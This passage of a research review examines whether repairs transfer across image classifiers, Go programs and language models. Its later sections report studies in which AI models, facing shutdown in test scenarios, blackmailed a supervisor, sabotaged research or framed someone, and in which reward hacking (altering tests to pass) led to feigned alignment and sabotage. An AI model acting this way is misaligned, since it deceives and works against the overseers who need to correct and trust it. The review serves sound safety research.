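An attacker who can change every number by 0.04 can lower the weak numbers' total from 200 to −200, but can't turn a strong number of 1 into −1. An attacker whose changes can add up to at most 2 can turn the strong number from 1 into −1, but can lower the weak numbers' total only from 200 to 198.

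Tramèr and Boneh prove that every classifier on this task has an average error of at least 50% across the two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same answer. They prove nearly the same result for small pixel changes combined with small rotations and shifts of the picture. Whether a feature is robust in Ilyas and colleagues' sense therefore depends on which changes the attacker may make.

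Real pictures are much more complicated than this task, and Tramèr and Boneh do not treat the proof as evidence that real classifiers must fail. They also trained networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, using several attacks at once. Although this training included every type of attack used in testing, the networks' error was usually 5 to 10 points higher than that of networks trained against only the attack being tested.

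The worst result was on the digits. One network trained against attacks with three kinds of size limit seemed to resist all three, but its accuracy was only 52% under attacks that need no gradient. It had learned to give misleading gradients for two of the three, a problem called gradient masking. A developer who tested this repair only with the kind of attack used in training would have thought it worked.

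Two later lines of work deal with attacks that a developer has not foreseen. One is *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, a benchmark paper by Kaufmann and colleagues that first appeared in 2019. The benchmark later grew to include eighteen new attacks that fall outside the usual limits on how much an attack may change an image. Kaufmann and colleagues found that existing measures of robustness did not reflect how well a model would do on the new attacks, and that some other training methods did better than the standard defences.

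Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi had more success with a broader S in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020). They limited changes by a neural network's estimate of how different two pictures look to a person, then tested the trained models on five types of attack not used in training. Counting a picture as correct only if the model withstood all five, they more than doubled the accuracy of the next best model. The fix did transfer to other attacks, but all five make changes that a person would hardly notice, unlike pasting in a traffic light.

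### From pixel-level fixes to natural pictures

Most failures in deployment happen without an attacker. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori et al., 2020) compared 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 test conditions. Some conditions were artificial, such as added noise or adversarial changes, and others used real photographs from new sources. Models that were more robust to the artificial changes often showed little or no improvement on the real photographs. The main exception was training on larger and more varied datasets, which helped in several cases but left most of the accuracy gap between the original test images and the new photographs.

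The linear example shows why. Adversarial training would make the score less sensitive to the aligned pattern of 150,528 signs, but camera noise almost never produces that pattern. A new camera or an unusual viewpoint makes large changes to the image that fall outside S.

### Retraining on feature-level attacks

Casper and colleagues, whose study found the bee and the traffic light, also tested whether training helps against their feature-level attacks. For each of five pairs of similar classes, such as alligator and crocodile, they made a set of 1,024 pictures, half from each class. Half of the pictures contained an attack and half did not, so the network could not use the presence of a patch to decide between the classes. They then trained the network to tell the two classes apart.

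| Type of attack | Mean gain in accuracy | Range over the five pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into a photograph | 0.60 | 0.38–0.69 |
| Change to one region of a generated picture | 0.32 | 0.28–0.39 |
| Change to the whole picture's texture | 0.33 | 0.13–0.49 |

Accuracy rose by an average of 0.42 across all the attacks and pairs. These gains are large, but the baseline must have been very low. An increase of 0.69 means that accuracy started at 0.31 or less, whereas guessing between two classes would give 0.50. A network that wasn't trained against the attacks should still classify most unaltered pictures correctly, so the figures probably refer only to the attacked pictures.

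This experiment tests, at most, new images under the same attack. Casper and colleagues do not say whether they measured accuracy on held-out images. If they did not, some of the gain may come from memorizing the training images. They made the attacks before training began, so the result doesn't show whether a new search against the retrained network would find equally effective patches. Adversarial training as in the min-max formula includes that search in every round.

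The other grades remain untested, though some would have been easy to test. The researchers trained separately on each type of attack but did not test the network trained on patches against the other two types. They also did not paste in a real traffic light after the training or return to the full task of choosing among 1,000 labels. In the later SNAFUE paper, Casper and colleagues produced thousands of natural patches that fool a classifier, but left retraining on them to future work.

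### Fine-tuning on failures in real photographs

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) introduces a tool called AdaVision. A user describes a kind of picture, such as "stop sign in snow", and the tool retrieves matching photographs from a collection of five billion. The user marks the ones the vision model gets wrong, and the tool looks for more like them. A language model suggests further topics to try.

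The researchers took 20 failures from each of 30 topics that AdaVision had found for six objects, including bananas, brooms and lemons. They fine-tuned a large ImageNet classifier on these 600 photographs. As a control, they fine-tuned the same model on 600 generic photographs of the six objects.

| Test pictures | Before | After generic photographs | After discovered failures |
|---|---|---|---|
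| New photographs of the 30 topics | 72.6% | 82.5% | 91.2% |
| The same topics, from Google Images | 76.7% | 82.9% | 90.6% |
| 19 control topics | 91.3% | 90.8% | 91.9% |
| ImageNet, all classes | 88.4% | 88.5% | 88.4% |
| Five test sets from other sources, the six objects only | 78.0% | 82.1% | 84.0% |

The first row is good evidence that the fix transfers to natural failures, because these are real photographs that the model did not train on. The control topics address a likely side effect. The original model often labelled lemons next to tea as consommé, so a careless repair might have taught it to call every bowl of consommé a lemon. Gao and colleagues therefore included consommé among the control topics and found no overall loss of accuracy on them.

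On new photographs of the topics, accuracy rose by 18.6 points. Generic photographs of objects such as bananas and brooms accounted for 9.9 of those points, and the discovered failures for the other 8.7. On the five other test sets, which include sketches and objects in unusual positions, accuracy rose by 6.0 points, with 4.1 from generic photographs and 1.9 from the discovered failures. Knowing the failures therefore helped most on pictures similar to them, while most of the gain on the other test sets came from having more photographs of the objects.

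Gao and colleagues also tested the topics on a ResNet-50, a smaller and older network that they had not used in the search. It failed on 56.9% of the pictures, compared with 15.7% of generic photographs of the same objects. Since the flaws carried over, fine-tuning on the 600 photographs might well repair the ResNet-50 too, but the researchers did not try it. They warn that smaller models may forget more of their earlier training when fine-tuned.

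### SpuFix and other classifiers

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) tested a repair on other models. Their example is the hummingbird class in ImageNet. About 15% of its training photographs show a bird feeder, and classifiers label pictures of feeders as hummingbirds even when there is no bird.

The method splits the score for a class, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's last internal layer, into components chosen to capture the main ways the class's training photographs differ. For hummingbirds, one component responded to feeders. A person looked at ten components for each of the 1,000 classes, which took about 13 hours, and a second person checked the ones marked as spurious. This left 322 spurious features in 233 classes.

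The repair, SpuFix, subtracts whatever these components add to the score:

repaired score = f(x) − Σ max(αₗ(x), 0)

Here f(x) is the original score for the class, αₗ(x) is the contribution of component l, and the sum runs over the spurious components. Suppose a picture of a bee on a feeder scores 9 for "hummingbird" and 6 for "bee", and the feeder contributes 4 of the 9. After the repair, "hummingbird" scores 5, so the label becomes "bee". The repair doesn't require retraining the network or labeling more pictures.

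The same subtraction would make no sense in another classifier, because it arranges its internal numbers differently. Neuhaus and colleagues instead run the hummingbird training photographs through both networks. In the new network, they find the direction whose values correlate most closely with the old network's feeder component, then remove its positive part. The record of how much of the feature each photograph contains carries over, but the developer of the new model has to fit the repair again.

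To measure the result, the researchers collected 75 photographs for each of 100 classes, all showing the class's spurious feature without the object. They used AUC, the probability that a random picture of the object scores higher for the class than a random picture of the feature alone. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

| Classifier | AUC before | AUC after SpuFix | Share of the gap to 1 that closed |
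|---|---|---|---|
| The ResNet50 used to find the features | 0.630 | 0.763 | 36% |
| ResNet101 | 0.748 | 0.795 | 19% |
| VOLO-D5 (larger input) | 0.882 | 0.907 | 21% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.819 | 8% |
| EVA-G (larger input) | 0.919 | 0.925 | 7% |

The repair transfers to other models, but usually with a much smaller effect. Most of the dozens of classifiers in the study gained less than 0.02. However, the repair rarely lowered ordinary accuracy by more than 0.1 points and made almost no classifier worse on the spurious features, so developers have little reason to avoid it.

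In one comparison, changing the training data improved AUC more than SpuFix did. ImageNet-21k is a larger collection in which some of the spurious features, such as bird feeders, are classes of their own. A ViT-B network trained only on the usual 1,000 classes had an AUC of 0.850, which SpuFix raised to 0.859. A version trained on ImageNet-21k beforehand had an AUC of 0.917 without SpuFix. That version was also a more accurate classifier in general, so the new labels may not explain all of the improvement.

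### Repairs that strengthen another spurious feature

SpuFix and AdaVision target particular features, and neither study looked systematically for other features that might take over. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) did so with a new set of pictures called UrbanCars, in which the task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. In training, the background matches the type of car 95% of the time, and so does an object pasted beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. A classifier can therefore do well without relying much on the car itself.

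One of the repairs tested, group DRO, gives more weight in training to whichever group of pictures has the highest loss. The developer has to label the groups. The table shows how much accuracy fell when one or both clues were misleading, compared with accuracy on pictures distributed as in training.

| Training | Misleading background | Misleading object | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
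| Group DRO, backgrounds labelled | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO, objects labelled | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labelled | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |

A developer who knew only about the backgrounds would have seen that problem nearly disappear, while the drop in accuracy from misleading objects more than doubled. The same happened with all four label-based methods Li and colleagues tried. The pictures are artificial composites, so this test belongs with other attacks, but the clues are ordinary things found in real photographs.

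Many of ImageNet's training photographs of cartons happen to have a watermark in Chinese characters, and classifiers learned to treat watermarks as a sign of cartons. Adding a watermark to every test picture lowered a standard ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%.

In ImageNet classifiers, training that reduced dependence on texture seemed to slightly increase dependence on a watermark. Li and colleagues measured watermark dependence by how much the watermark raised accuracy on real cartons. The rise was 30 points after ordinary training and 36 after the texture training. But the test set has only 50 cartons, so the difference is three pictures. Over all classes, the loss of accuracy from the watermark grew by only half a point. The evidence for this effect is much weaker in ImageNet than in UrbanCars.

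Li and colleagues also describe a repair without this problem. Their Last Layer Ensemble trains a separate final layer for each known spurious feature, and a small classifier that sets each layer's weight for a given picture. On UrbanCars, the three drops shrank to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points, and on ImageNet every measure improved over ordinary training. The developer must know in advance what kinds of spurious features there are, but not which pictures contain them.

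### Why one repair can undo another's help

*MiMu* (2025), a paper on reducing several spurious features at once, listed how those features interact as an open question. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) has since explained the interaction for a simple linear model, in which each feature raises the correct label's score if it points to that label and lowers it if it points to a wrong one.

Suppose a model labels a photo "bee" if its score is above zero and "fly" otherwise. In one photo of a bee, the insect itself adds 2 to the score, a flowery background adds 1.5 and a pair of coloured circles subtracts 3. The total is 0.5, so the model correctly labels the photo "bee". If the developer retrains the model to ignore backgrounds, the total falls to −1 and the label changes to "fly". The repair worked as intended, but it introduced an error because the background, though a bad reason to label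 the insect a bee, had been offsetting the circles.

The repair is still worth making, by the same arithmetic. In the worst case both clues mislead, and the total is 2 − 1.5 − 3 = −2.5. Ignoring the background raises this to −1. Alavi proves that in this model, neutralizing one more spurious feature can never lower accuracy on the worst group of pictures, though it may lower accuracy on other groups. The UrbanCars results are consistent with this. In all eight tests where a method had labels for only one clue, accuracy with both clues misleading was higher than after ordinary training.

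The developer also doesn't always have to remove every spurious feature. If the model ignored the circles instead, the lowest possible total would be 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and every picture in the example would get the right label. The real evidence only has to outweigh all the spurious features that remain, so the developer should remove the strongest one first.

Deep networks largely behaved as predicted, even though they are not linear. Alavi added four artificial clues, such as a coloured border, to photographs of cats and dogs and trained networks with every combination of clues neutralized. Of the statistically significant changes in accuracy, 97.6% were in the predicted direction. With eight clues, neutralizing four lowered accuracy by an average of 42.4 percentage points on pictures where only the other four were misleading. Training a network to ignore some spurious features did not teach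 it to ignore others.

On photographs of birds, the harm was milder. Here the clues were the background and a watermark.

| Clues neutralized | Misleading background only | Misleading watermark only | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 97.3% | 66.5% |
| Background | – | 93.5% | 93.4% |
| Watermark | 86.2% | – | 85.8% |
| Both | – | – | 98.2% |

The eight-clue experiment also showed that tests that only count changed labels can miss spurious features. Changing one clue at a time rarely changed the label, because the other clues outweighed it. In three of five runs, the label-counting test found no spurious features. A test that measured the change in the score found all eight. Developers who check a repair should therefore record the model's confidence as well as its label.

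Alavi's repair depends on being able to edit a feature without changing the object. When only the background was neutralized and 5% of the edited training pictures contained the wrong kind of bird, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. Automatic editing tools can also leave the background unchanged. On the standard Waterbirds test, exact edits raised worst-group accuracy from 74.1% to 93.5%, but edits by a generative model raised it only to 80.0%. Across the bird and car tests, only 14% to 43% of the generated edits that passed inspection had changed the background.

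This makes AdaVision's clean result easier to interpret. Its control topics covered the labels that the repair was most likely to damage, but nobody varied the other clues in those photographs one by one. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) finds this gap common and objects that the usual evaluation checks whether a model avoids the known spurious feature, but not whether it now uses meaningful ones.

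### New hospitals

Medical imaging provides the clearest test of whether fixes work in new settings. Yang and colleagues tested this in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), using chest X-rays from six datasets around the world as well as skin and eye images. They confirmed that models use demographic attributes, such as a patient's race or age, as spurious features when diagnosing disease, which can lead to more errors for some groups than for others.

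Corrections to the training reduced these gaps on data similar to the original, often without much loss of accuracy. On data from elsewhere, the models that had previously been fairest often no longer were. Models whose internal representations contained less demographic information tended to do better in the new settings.

A correction can fail in this way if it compensates for a dependence without removing it. Suppose the scanner at one hospital makes a model's disease scores 5 points too low for women, and the developer closes the gap by adding 5 points to women's scores. At another hospital, where the scanner doesn't cause this bias, the same correction makes women's scores 5 points too high. In the terms used for stability, the scanner is a background circumstance that the correction relies on. A model that doesn't use the patient's sex has less that can go wrong when the scanner changes.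 This fits what Yang and colleagues found, although their study does not establish that this is the reason.

### Comparing the two kinds of fix

| Grade | Pixel-level fixes | Feature-level fixes |
|---|---|---|
| New images, same attack | What adversarial training is designed for; weaker when it must cover several attacks | Large gains for Casper and colleagues, perhaps on the training pictures |
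| Other attacks | Often poor; better with a perceptual limit | Can get worse unless the repair covers the other features too |
| Natural failures | Little or no gain in most cases | 18.6 points for Gao and colleagues, about half of it from generic photographs |
| Other models | Each model needs its own adversarial training | Mostly small gains from SpuFix, after refitting |
| Other places of use | Little or no gain in most cases | 6.0 points for Gao and colleagues, mostly from generic photographs; fairness corrections often failed |

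On natural failures, the feature-level fixes have the better record, but this doesn't show that they are better in general, because the studies measure different things. Accuracy after adversarial training is measured against an opponent who searches for the worst allowed change to every picture. The 91.2% for AdaVision is an average over photographs that were not chosen to defeat the repaired model. A new search might find many more failures, and the researchers ran only one round of testing and repair.

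The tests also favour each fix because they measure it on the problem it was designed to solve. Tramèr and Boneh did not paste objects into their pictures, and Gao and colleagues did not run a pixel-level attack on their fine-tuned model. Each fix may well leave the other problem unchanged.

The SpuFix study comes closest to a comparison on the same model, because Neuhaus and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to find spurious features and also tested an ordinary network of the same design.

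| ResNet50 | AUC without SpuFix | AUC with SpuFix |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.851 | 0.860 |
| Adversarial training | 0.630 | 0.763 |

At face value, adversarial training made the model depend far more on spurious features, and SpuFix recovered over half of the difference. But the comparison is unfair to the adversarially trained network, because Neuhaus and colleagues used its internal numbers to pick the test photographs. The selection probably isn't the whole explanation, since a second adversarially trained ResNet50, which wasn't used to pick them, scored only 0.651. Two networks trained in similar ways may share weaknesses, though. The ordinary network was also much more accurate on ImageNet, at 81.2% against 57.4%, and more accurate classifiers in the study tended to score better on this test. There is no evidence in the table that a pixel-level fix helps with recognizable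 features, and the results aren't enough to tell whether such a fix does harm.

None of these studies applied each kind of fix to the same starting model and then tested both resulting models on pixel-level attacks and on recognizable features. An experiment could compare an ordinary classifier with four copies: one adversarially trained, one fine-tuned on discovered failures, one given both treatments, and one given the same amount of extra training on generic photographs. Each copy would also need a new search for failures, because a repaired model may fail on pictures that the original got right.

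## Do fixes transfer in Go programs and language models?

In the board game Go, researchers have repeatedly searched a repaired program for new failures. People could describe the program's main flaw, reproduce it and explain it to beginners.

### The ring attack on KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19 points. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Much of the skill is in judging which groups are safe from capture.

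KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public in 2022, learned by playing against itself. For any position, its neural network estimates the chance of winning and gives each possible move a probability. The program then searches ahead through possible continuations. Engineers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move, and more visits make it stronger. By late 2023, KataGo needed only 64 visits to play at a superhuman level.

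Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary learned by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights.

A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first adversary exploited this by getting KataGo, playing without search, to pass while the adversary was ahead on points. The adversary won 99.9% of games after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change. The rule ended this attack and barely weakened KataGo, which won 461 of 1,000 games against the version without the rule when both used 2,048 visits.

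Wang and colleagues attacked the repaired program in the same way and found a more serious flaw. KataGo builds a ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's, and the adversary surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo misjudges the danger to the ring, and the adversary captures all of it. This adversary won all 1,048 games when the repaired program played without search, and 95.7% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. Even at ten million visits, KataGo without the passing rule lost 72% of games.

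The adversary loses to amateurs, so it does not beat KataGo simply by playing better Go. It also won games against other superhuman programs that it had not trained against. Human experts learned the strategy and used it to beat several of these programs consistently, without help from a computer. The claim that such programs misjudge rings is therefore unusually stable across different programs, amounts of search and opponents. KataGo's developer knew what was wrong and could produce as many training examples as the computing budget allowed.

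### Three defences

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of removing the flaw. They played each defended program against the original adversary and then trained new adversaries against that program.

| Defence | Games lost to the original adversary | Games lost to new adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| Training games that start from ring positions | None | 91% at 512 visits; 65% at 4,096 visits; 56% at 65,536 visits (a later version) |
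| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few percent | 81% at 512 visits; 42% at 65,536 visits |
| A different network design | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

KataGo's developer had already begun the first defence in December 2022, by starting 0.08% of the program's games against itself from hand-written positions based on the attack. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found other ring positions. The original adversary never beat the resulting program, but after Tseng and colleagues trained it further against that program, it won 92% of games. This extra training took 8% of the computing power used for the defence, and the new strategy was only a slight variant of the old one.

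Another adversary exploits a flaw unrelated to rings. It sets up a position in which KataGo gives away two stones and then needs to capture one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier position forbids that capture. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the moves the rule makes illegal. In February 2024 the developer added positions from this attack and from a newer ring attack to the training games. By May, a new adversary was beating KataGo in 56% of games at 65,536 visits, using a larger and more elongated ring.

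For the second defence, the researchers repeated the search for attacks after every repair, as in adversarial training for image classifiers. In each of nine rounds, the program played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The researchers then trained the adversary against the improved program. In every round, the program soon won more than 95% of games against the adversary it had trained on. The final version also beat all the earlier ones.

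The defended program still lost 42% of games at 65,536 visits to an adversary trained against its final version. A separate adversary that had never played any of the intermediate versions also found a ring attack. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, after training with less than 5% of the computing power used for the defended program. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, so the nine rounds made the program harder to attack, especially when the program searched more.

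The third defence tested the developer's suggested explanation of the flaw. KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods. The developer had suggested that such a network learns a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program on a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The program reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits and won two of three games against professionals.

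A ring adversary trained against this program won 78% of games. The original adversary, which had never played it, still won 2.5% at 512 visits. It probably did not win those games by playing well, since amateurs can beat it. Changing the design did not remove the flaw, so convolution is probably not the cause, although a much deeper transformer might behave differently. The researchers suspect the cause is self-play training, in which a program plays only against an opponent with identical strength and reasoning. None of the three defences replaced self-play, so that explanation remains untested.

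### Why the repairs did not cover all rings

The successful attacks differed in the size and position of the ring and in the small group inside it. To a person, these differences are subtle and hardly affect how to defend. Tseng and colleagues note that one can easily tell a novice what to do. The description "ring-shaped groups" covers all the variants, but the network learned something narrower from thousands of games.

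The developer had a good causal explanation of KataGo's losses, which led to training that stopped every attack it was built on, with little downside. But the explanation didn't show how to make the network treat all rings alike.

This test matters to anyone who expects opponents to adapt, though one could object that it is unfairly hard because each defended program faced an opponent trained specifically to beat it. Human experts also reproduced several of the new attacks. The first defence would have looked perfect in new games against the original adversary, a test similar to the one Gao and colleagues used when they judged their classifier by new photographs of known topics.

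Tseng and colleagues suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might still repair the flaw, since defending against any fixed attack takes little computing power. The obstacle is that finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. They also propose training methods that maintain many different opponents, which might discover rings without anyone pointing them out.

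### Teaching a language model cases or reasons

Nobody could give KataGo the one-sentence advice that helps a novice, because it learns only from positions and results. A language model learns from text, so developers can train it on examples of good behaviour, explanations of why the behaviour is good, or both. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared these options on Claude, Anthropic's family of models.

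The failure occurred in fictional scenarios where the model works as an agent, using tools such as email to carry out a task. In one scenario, the model reads that staff are about to wipe it and that the person in charge is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair. In two other scenarios, the model could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged over the three scenarios.

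Before trying repairs, the researchers considered three explanations. Anthropic's behavioural training might have rewarded such conduct by mistake, training for other skills might have produced it as a side effect, or the safety training might have had a gap. They favour the third explanation. The safety training consisted almost entirely of chats without tools, and they think that in an unfamiliar situation the model falls back on what it learned from its original training text, including science fiction about AIs that turn on people. Claude misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a different name, which partly supports this explanation. Changing the name leaves the temptation the same but weakens the link to the character that safety training had shaped.

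They then fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on different sets of conversations. The sizes in the table are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Training set | Size | Misbehaviour on the three scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Situations like the test, in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar situations, with the assistant explaining its values | 29 million | about 3% |
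| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

In the first two training sets, the assistant always resists the temptation. The researchers got better responses for the second set by giving the model that wrote them extra instructions, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to oppose deception. They deleted these instructions before training. The situations and final decisions were alike in both sets, so most of the difference between 15% and 3% must come from how the assistant responds, particularly the reasons it gives. The amount of data doesn't explain the difference, because the pattern was similar when the researchers repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 conversations per set.

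The advice set looks very different from the test. The user has the dilemma, the assistant has no tools, and the conversation might concern a copyright dispute. The set still worked as well as a set of test-like situations 28 times its size. In the last step of making it, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When the researchers left out this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. The new situations therefore did little without carefully reasoned answers. The rewriting may have improved the answers in other ways too, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of the reasoning.

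### Results outside the three scenarios

The researchers also ran an automated audit that covered a wider range of misconduct. Training on situations like those in the test lowered the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour on the audit. The model trained on advice had the best overall audit result.

Released models followed the same pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on synthetic versions of the scenarios, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Such a repair can leave a developer worse informed, because the test no longer detects a problem that still exists elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues think training directly on the failing cases is sensible for a narrow flaw, such as one trick that users play on a model, but they regard blackmail as a symptom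 of something broader.

Other training texts were even less like the test. The researchers had language models write documents about the constitution and fictional stories in which AIs behave admirably, then trained models on both before the usual chat training. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, and many described ordinary but difficult conversations. A large set of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These models started from an earlier stage of training, so the rates aren't comparable with those in the table. Adding about 12,000 stories to the documents cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the test.

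A fix made at one stage of training might disappear at the next, so the researchers put several versions of a smaller model through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. The benefit of the constitution documents lasted throughout. They also added tool descriptions to the chat exercises used in this training and varied the instructions more. The tools were useless for the tasks, yet behaviour in the three scenarios improved faster. The gain was small, but it came from changes that seem unrelated to harmful requests.

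Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a specification of intended behaviour, then fine-tuned them on examples. Two models given identical examples could end up with different values if the earlier documents differed. What a model learns from an example therefore depends on what it has already learned, which may help explain why the same fix works on one model and fails on another.

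These repairs transferred better than KataGo's, but the tests were also easier. Nobody trained an opponent to find new temptations for each repaired model, and Kutasov and colleagues list adversarial testing as future work. They can't rule out that a model that scored zero on the three scenarios would take harmful actions in a fourth. Most of their experiments also used small and medium-sized models.

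### Misbehaviour that begins with cheating on tasks

Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how developers score a task. For example, a model asked to make a program pass its tests might alter the tests. If this raises the score, further training will encourage it, regardless of any text about honesty in the model's earlier training.

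The consequences can spread well beyond the task. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding exercises that the company uses in its real training. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to share its developers' aims and attempt sabotage, none of which was part of the exercises.

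Standard safety training with chat-like prompts made the model behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved in agentic tasks. A developer who tested the repaired model only in conversation would have thought the problem was solved. Kutasov and colleagues later blamed the same gap for the blackmail, and more varied safety training was again one of the remedies that worked.

Preventing the cheating worked too. The remaining remedy was to tell the model during training that exploiting the scoring was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but it no longer developed the wider misbehaviour. If learning to cheat were enough to produce sabotage, permission would have made no difference, so the sabotage seems to depend on the model cheating against its developers' wishes. Knowing this gives developers another easy way to limit the wider misbehaviour, although permission does not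 reduce the cheating itself.

### An internal cause that researchers could reverse

Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it behave badly in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this kind of broad bad behaviour after narrow training emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) shows that it also occurs with narrow sets of wrong answers in other subjects, in reinforcement learning, and in models with no safety training.

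The OpenAI researchers searched the models' activations for directions that could explain the change. Several corresponded to kinds of character, and the most effective one represented a "toxic persona". Adding this direction to a model's activations made it misbehave more, and reducing it made a misaligned model behave better. The researchers could also use it to distinguish misaligned models from others, and sometimes to detect that a training run was going wrong before tests of the model's answers showed it.

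The misbehaviour was also easy to undo by fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless data, even when the data had nothing to do with alignment. This narrow repair had a broad effect, unlike KataGo's defences. One plausible reason is that the original narrow training had strengthened something shared by many kinds of bad behaviour, so weakening it reduced them all at once.

A developer could have tried retraining on harmless data without looking inside the model or knowing about the toxic persona, just as one can retrain a classifier on generic photographs. The success of the retraining therefore isn't evidence that the repair required finding the toxic persona feature. Finding it was still useful, because it explains how such unrelated failures can appear and disappear together and gives developers an early warning.

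Two papers from 2026 extend the result. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) examines four models with public weights using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many features, only a few of them active at a time. Training that caused misalignment strengthened features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened features for safety and for the model's identity as an assistant. The weakened identity is consistent with the Claude experiment, in which changing the AI's name made misbehaviour more common. Strengthening single features made previously aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Adjusting features also brought the rate of misaligned answers in misaligned models almost back to normal.

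Such experiments are open to two objections. Researchers usually find the feature by examining a model that already misbehaves, so the feature might be a by-product of the bad training instead of the cause of the misbehavior. Pushing any direction hard enough might also disturb a model. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), researchers addressed both problems. They identified a small set of persona directions before training any misaligned model, then compared interventions on those directions with interventions of the same size on random directions. The random controls matter because, with superposition, even an arbitrary change in activations will affect many features a little.

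### Where the behaviour comes from in the data

If persona features exist before the harmful fine-tuning, a developer might want to remove the training data that produced them. Vetter and colleagues traced the features that affected behaviour to a collection of one million web documents and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. Kutasov and colleagues' suspicion about science fiction is consistent with this finding. Developers would still have to train a model without such stories to learn whether deleting them helps.

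In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) of Google DeepMind give reasons for caution about deletion. They studied a version of the company's Gemini model that had learned its later behaviour only from example responses written by an earlier model, the teacher. Unlike other models, this version expressed negative emotions, was confused about the date, and resorted to blackmail in the same contrived scenario that Anthropic used.

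Engels and Nanda report that removing the examples that display an unwanted trait often works surprisingly badly. They also looked for the prompts responsible, and found small sets of them for date confusion and blackmail. The trait disappeared when another teacher wrote the responses to those prompts, but stayed when the researchers deleted the prompts.

Both changes intervene on the same part of the training data, but replacing the original teacher's responses with another teacher's removes the trait, while deleting the prompts and their responses does not. A causal claim about this data therefore has to specify the alternative it is being compared with. A report that "these prompts cause blackmail" would suggest deleting them, which fails. This may be because the trait also reaches the model through many other examples, so that deletion removes only one source, while the new responses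 counteract the trait.

Engels and Nanda discuss seven hypotheses about why filtering fails. The remaining examples may contain very mild forms of the trait that a filter misses. The model may also acquire the trait through subliminal learning, in which a model picks up traits from a teacher that started from the same initial weights, even when the training text is unrelated to the trait. Engels and Nanda traced much of the date confusion and blackmail to the teacher, but they still don't know which properties of the data carry these traits.

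### Automated repair of known failures

The repairs described so far took teams of researchers many attempts. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents that do this work. The agents propose training methods and data, train a model, measure the result and try again. Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave them ten failures to fix that public benchmarks already measure, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents had to improve several safety benchmarks at once without making the model much less capable.

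They succeeded on all ten. Chen and colleagues measure success by how much of the distance to a perfect score a method covers:

(score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

Anthropic reports that the agents' work on deception closed 85% of the gap to full honesty, compared with 20% for ideas from experienced human researchers. For example, a repair that raised a model's honesty from 60% to 94% of test cases would close 34 of the missing 40 points, or 85%. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because it sets the best of their ideas, refined through repeated testing, against the average human proposal.

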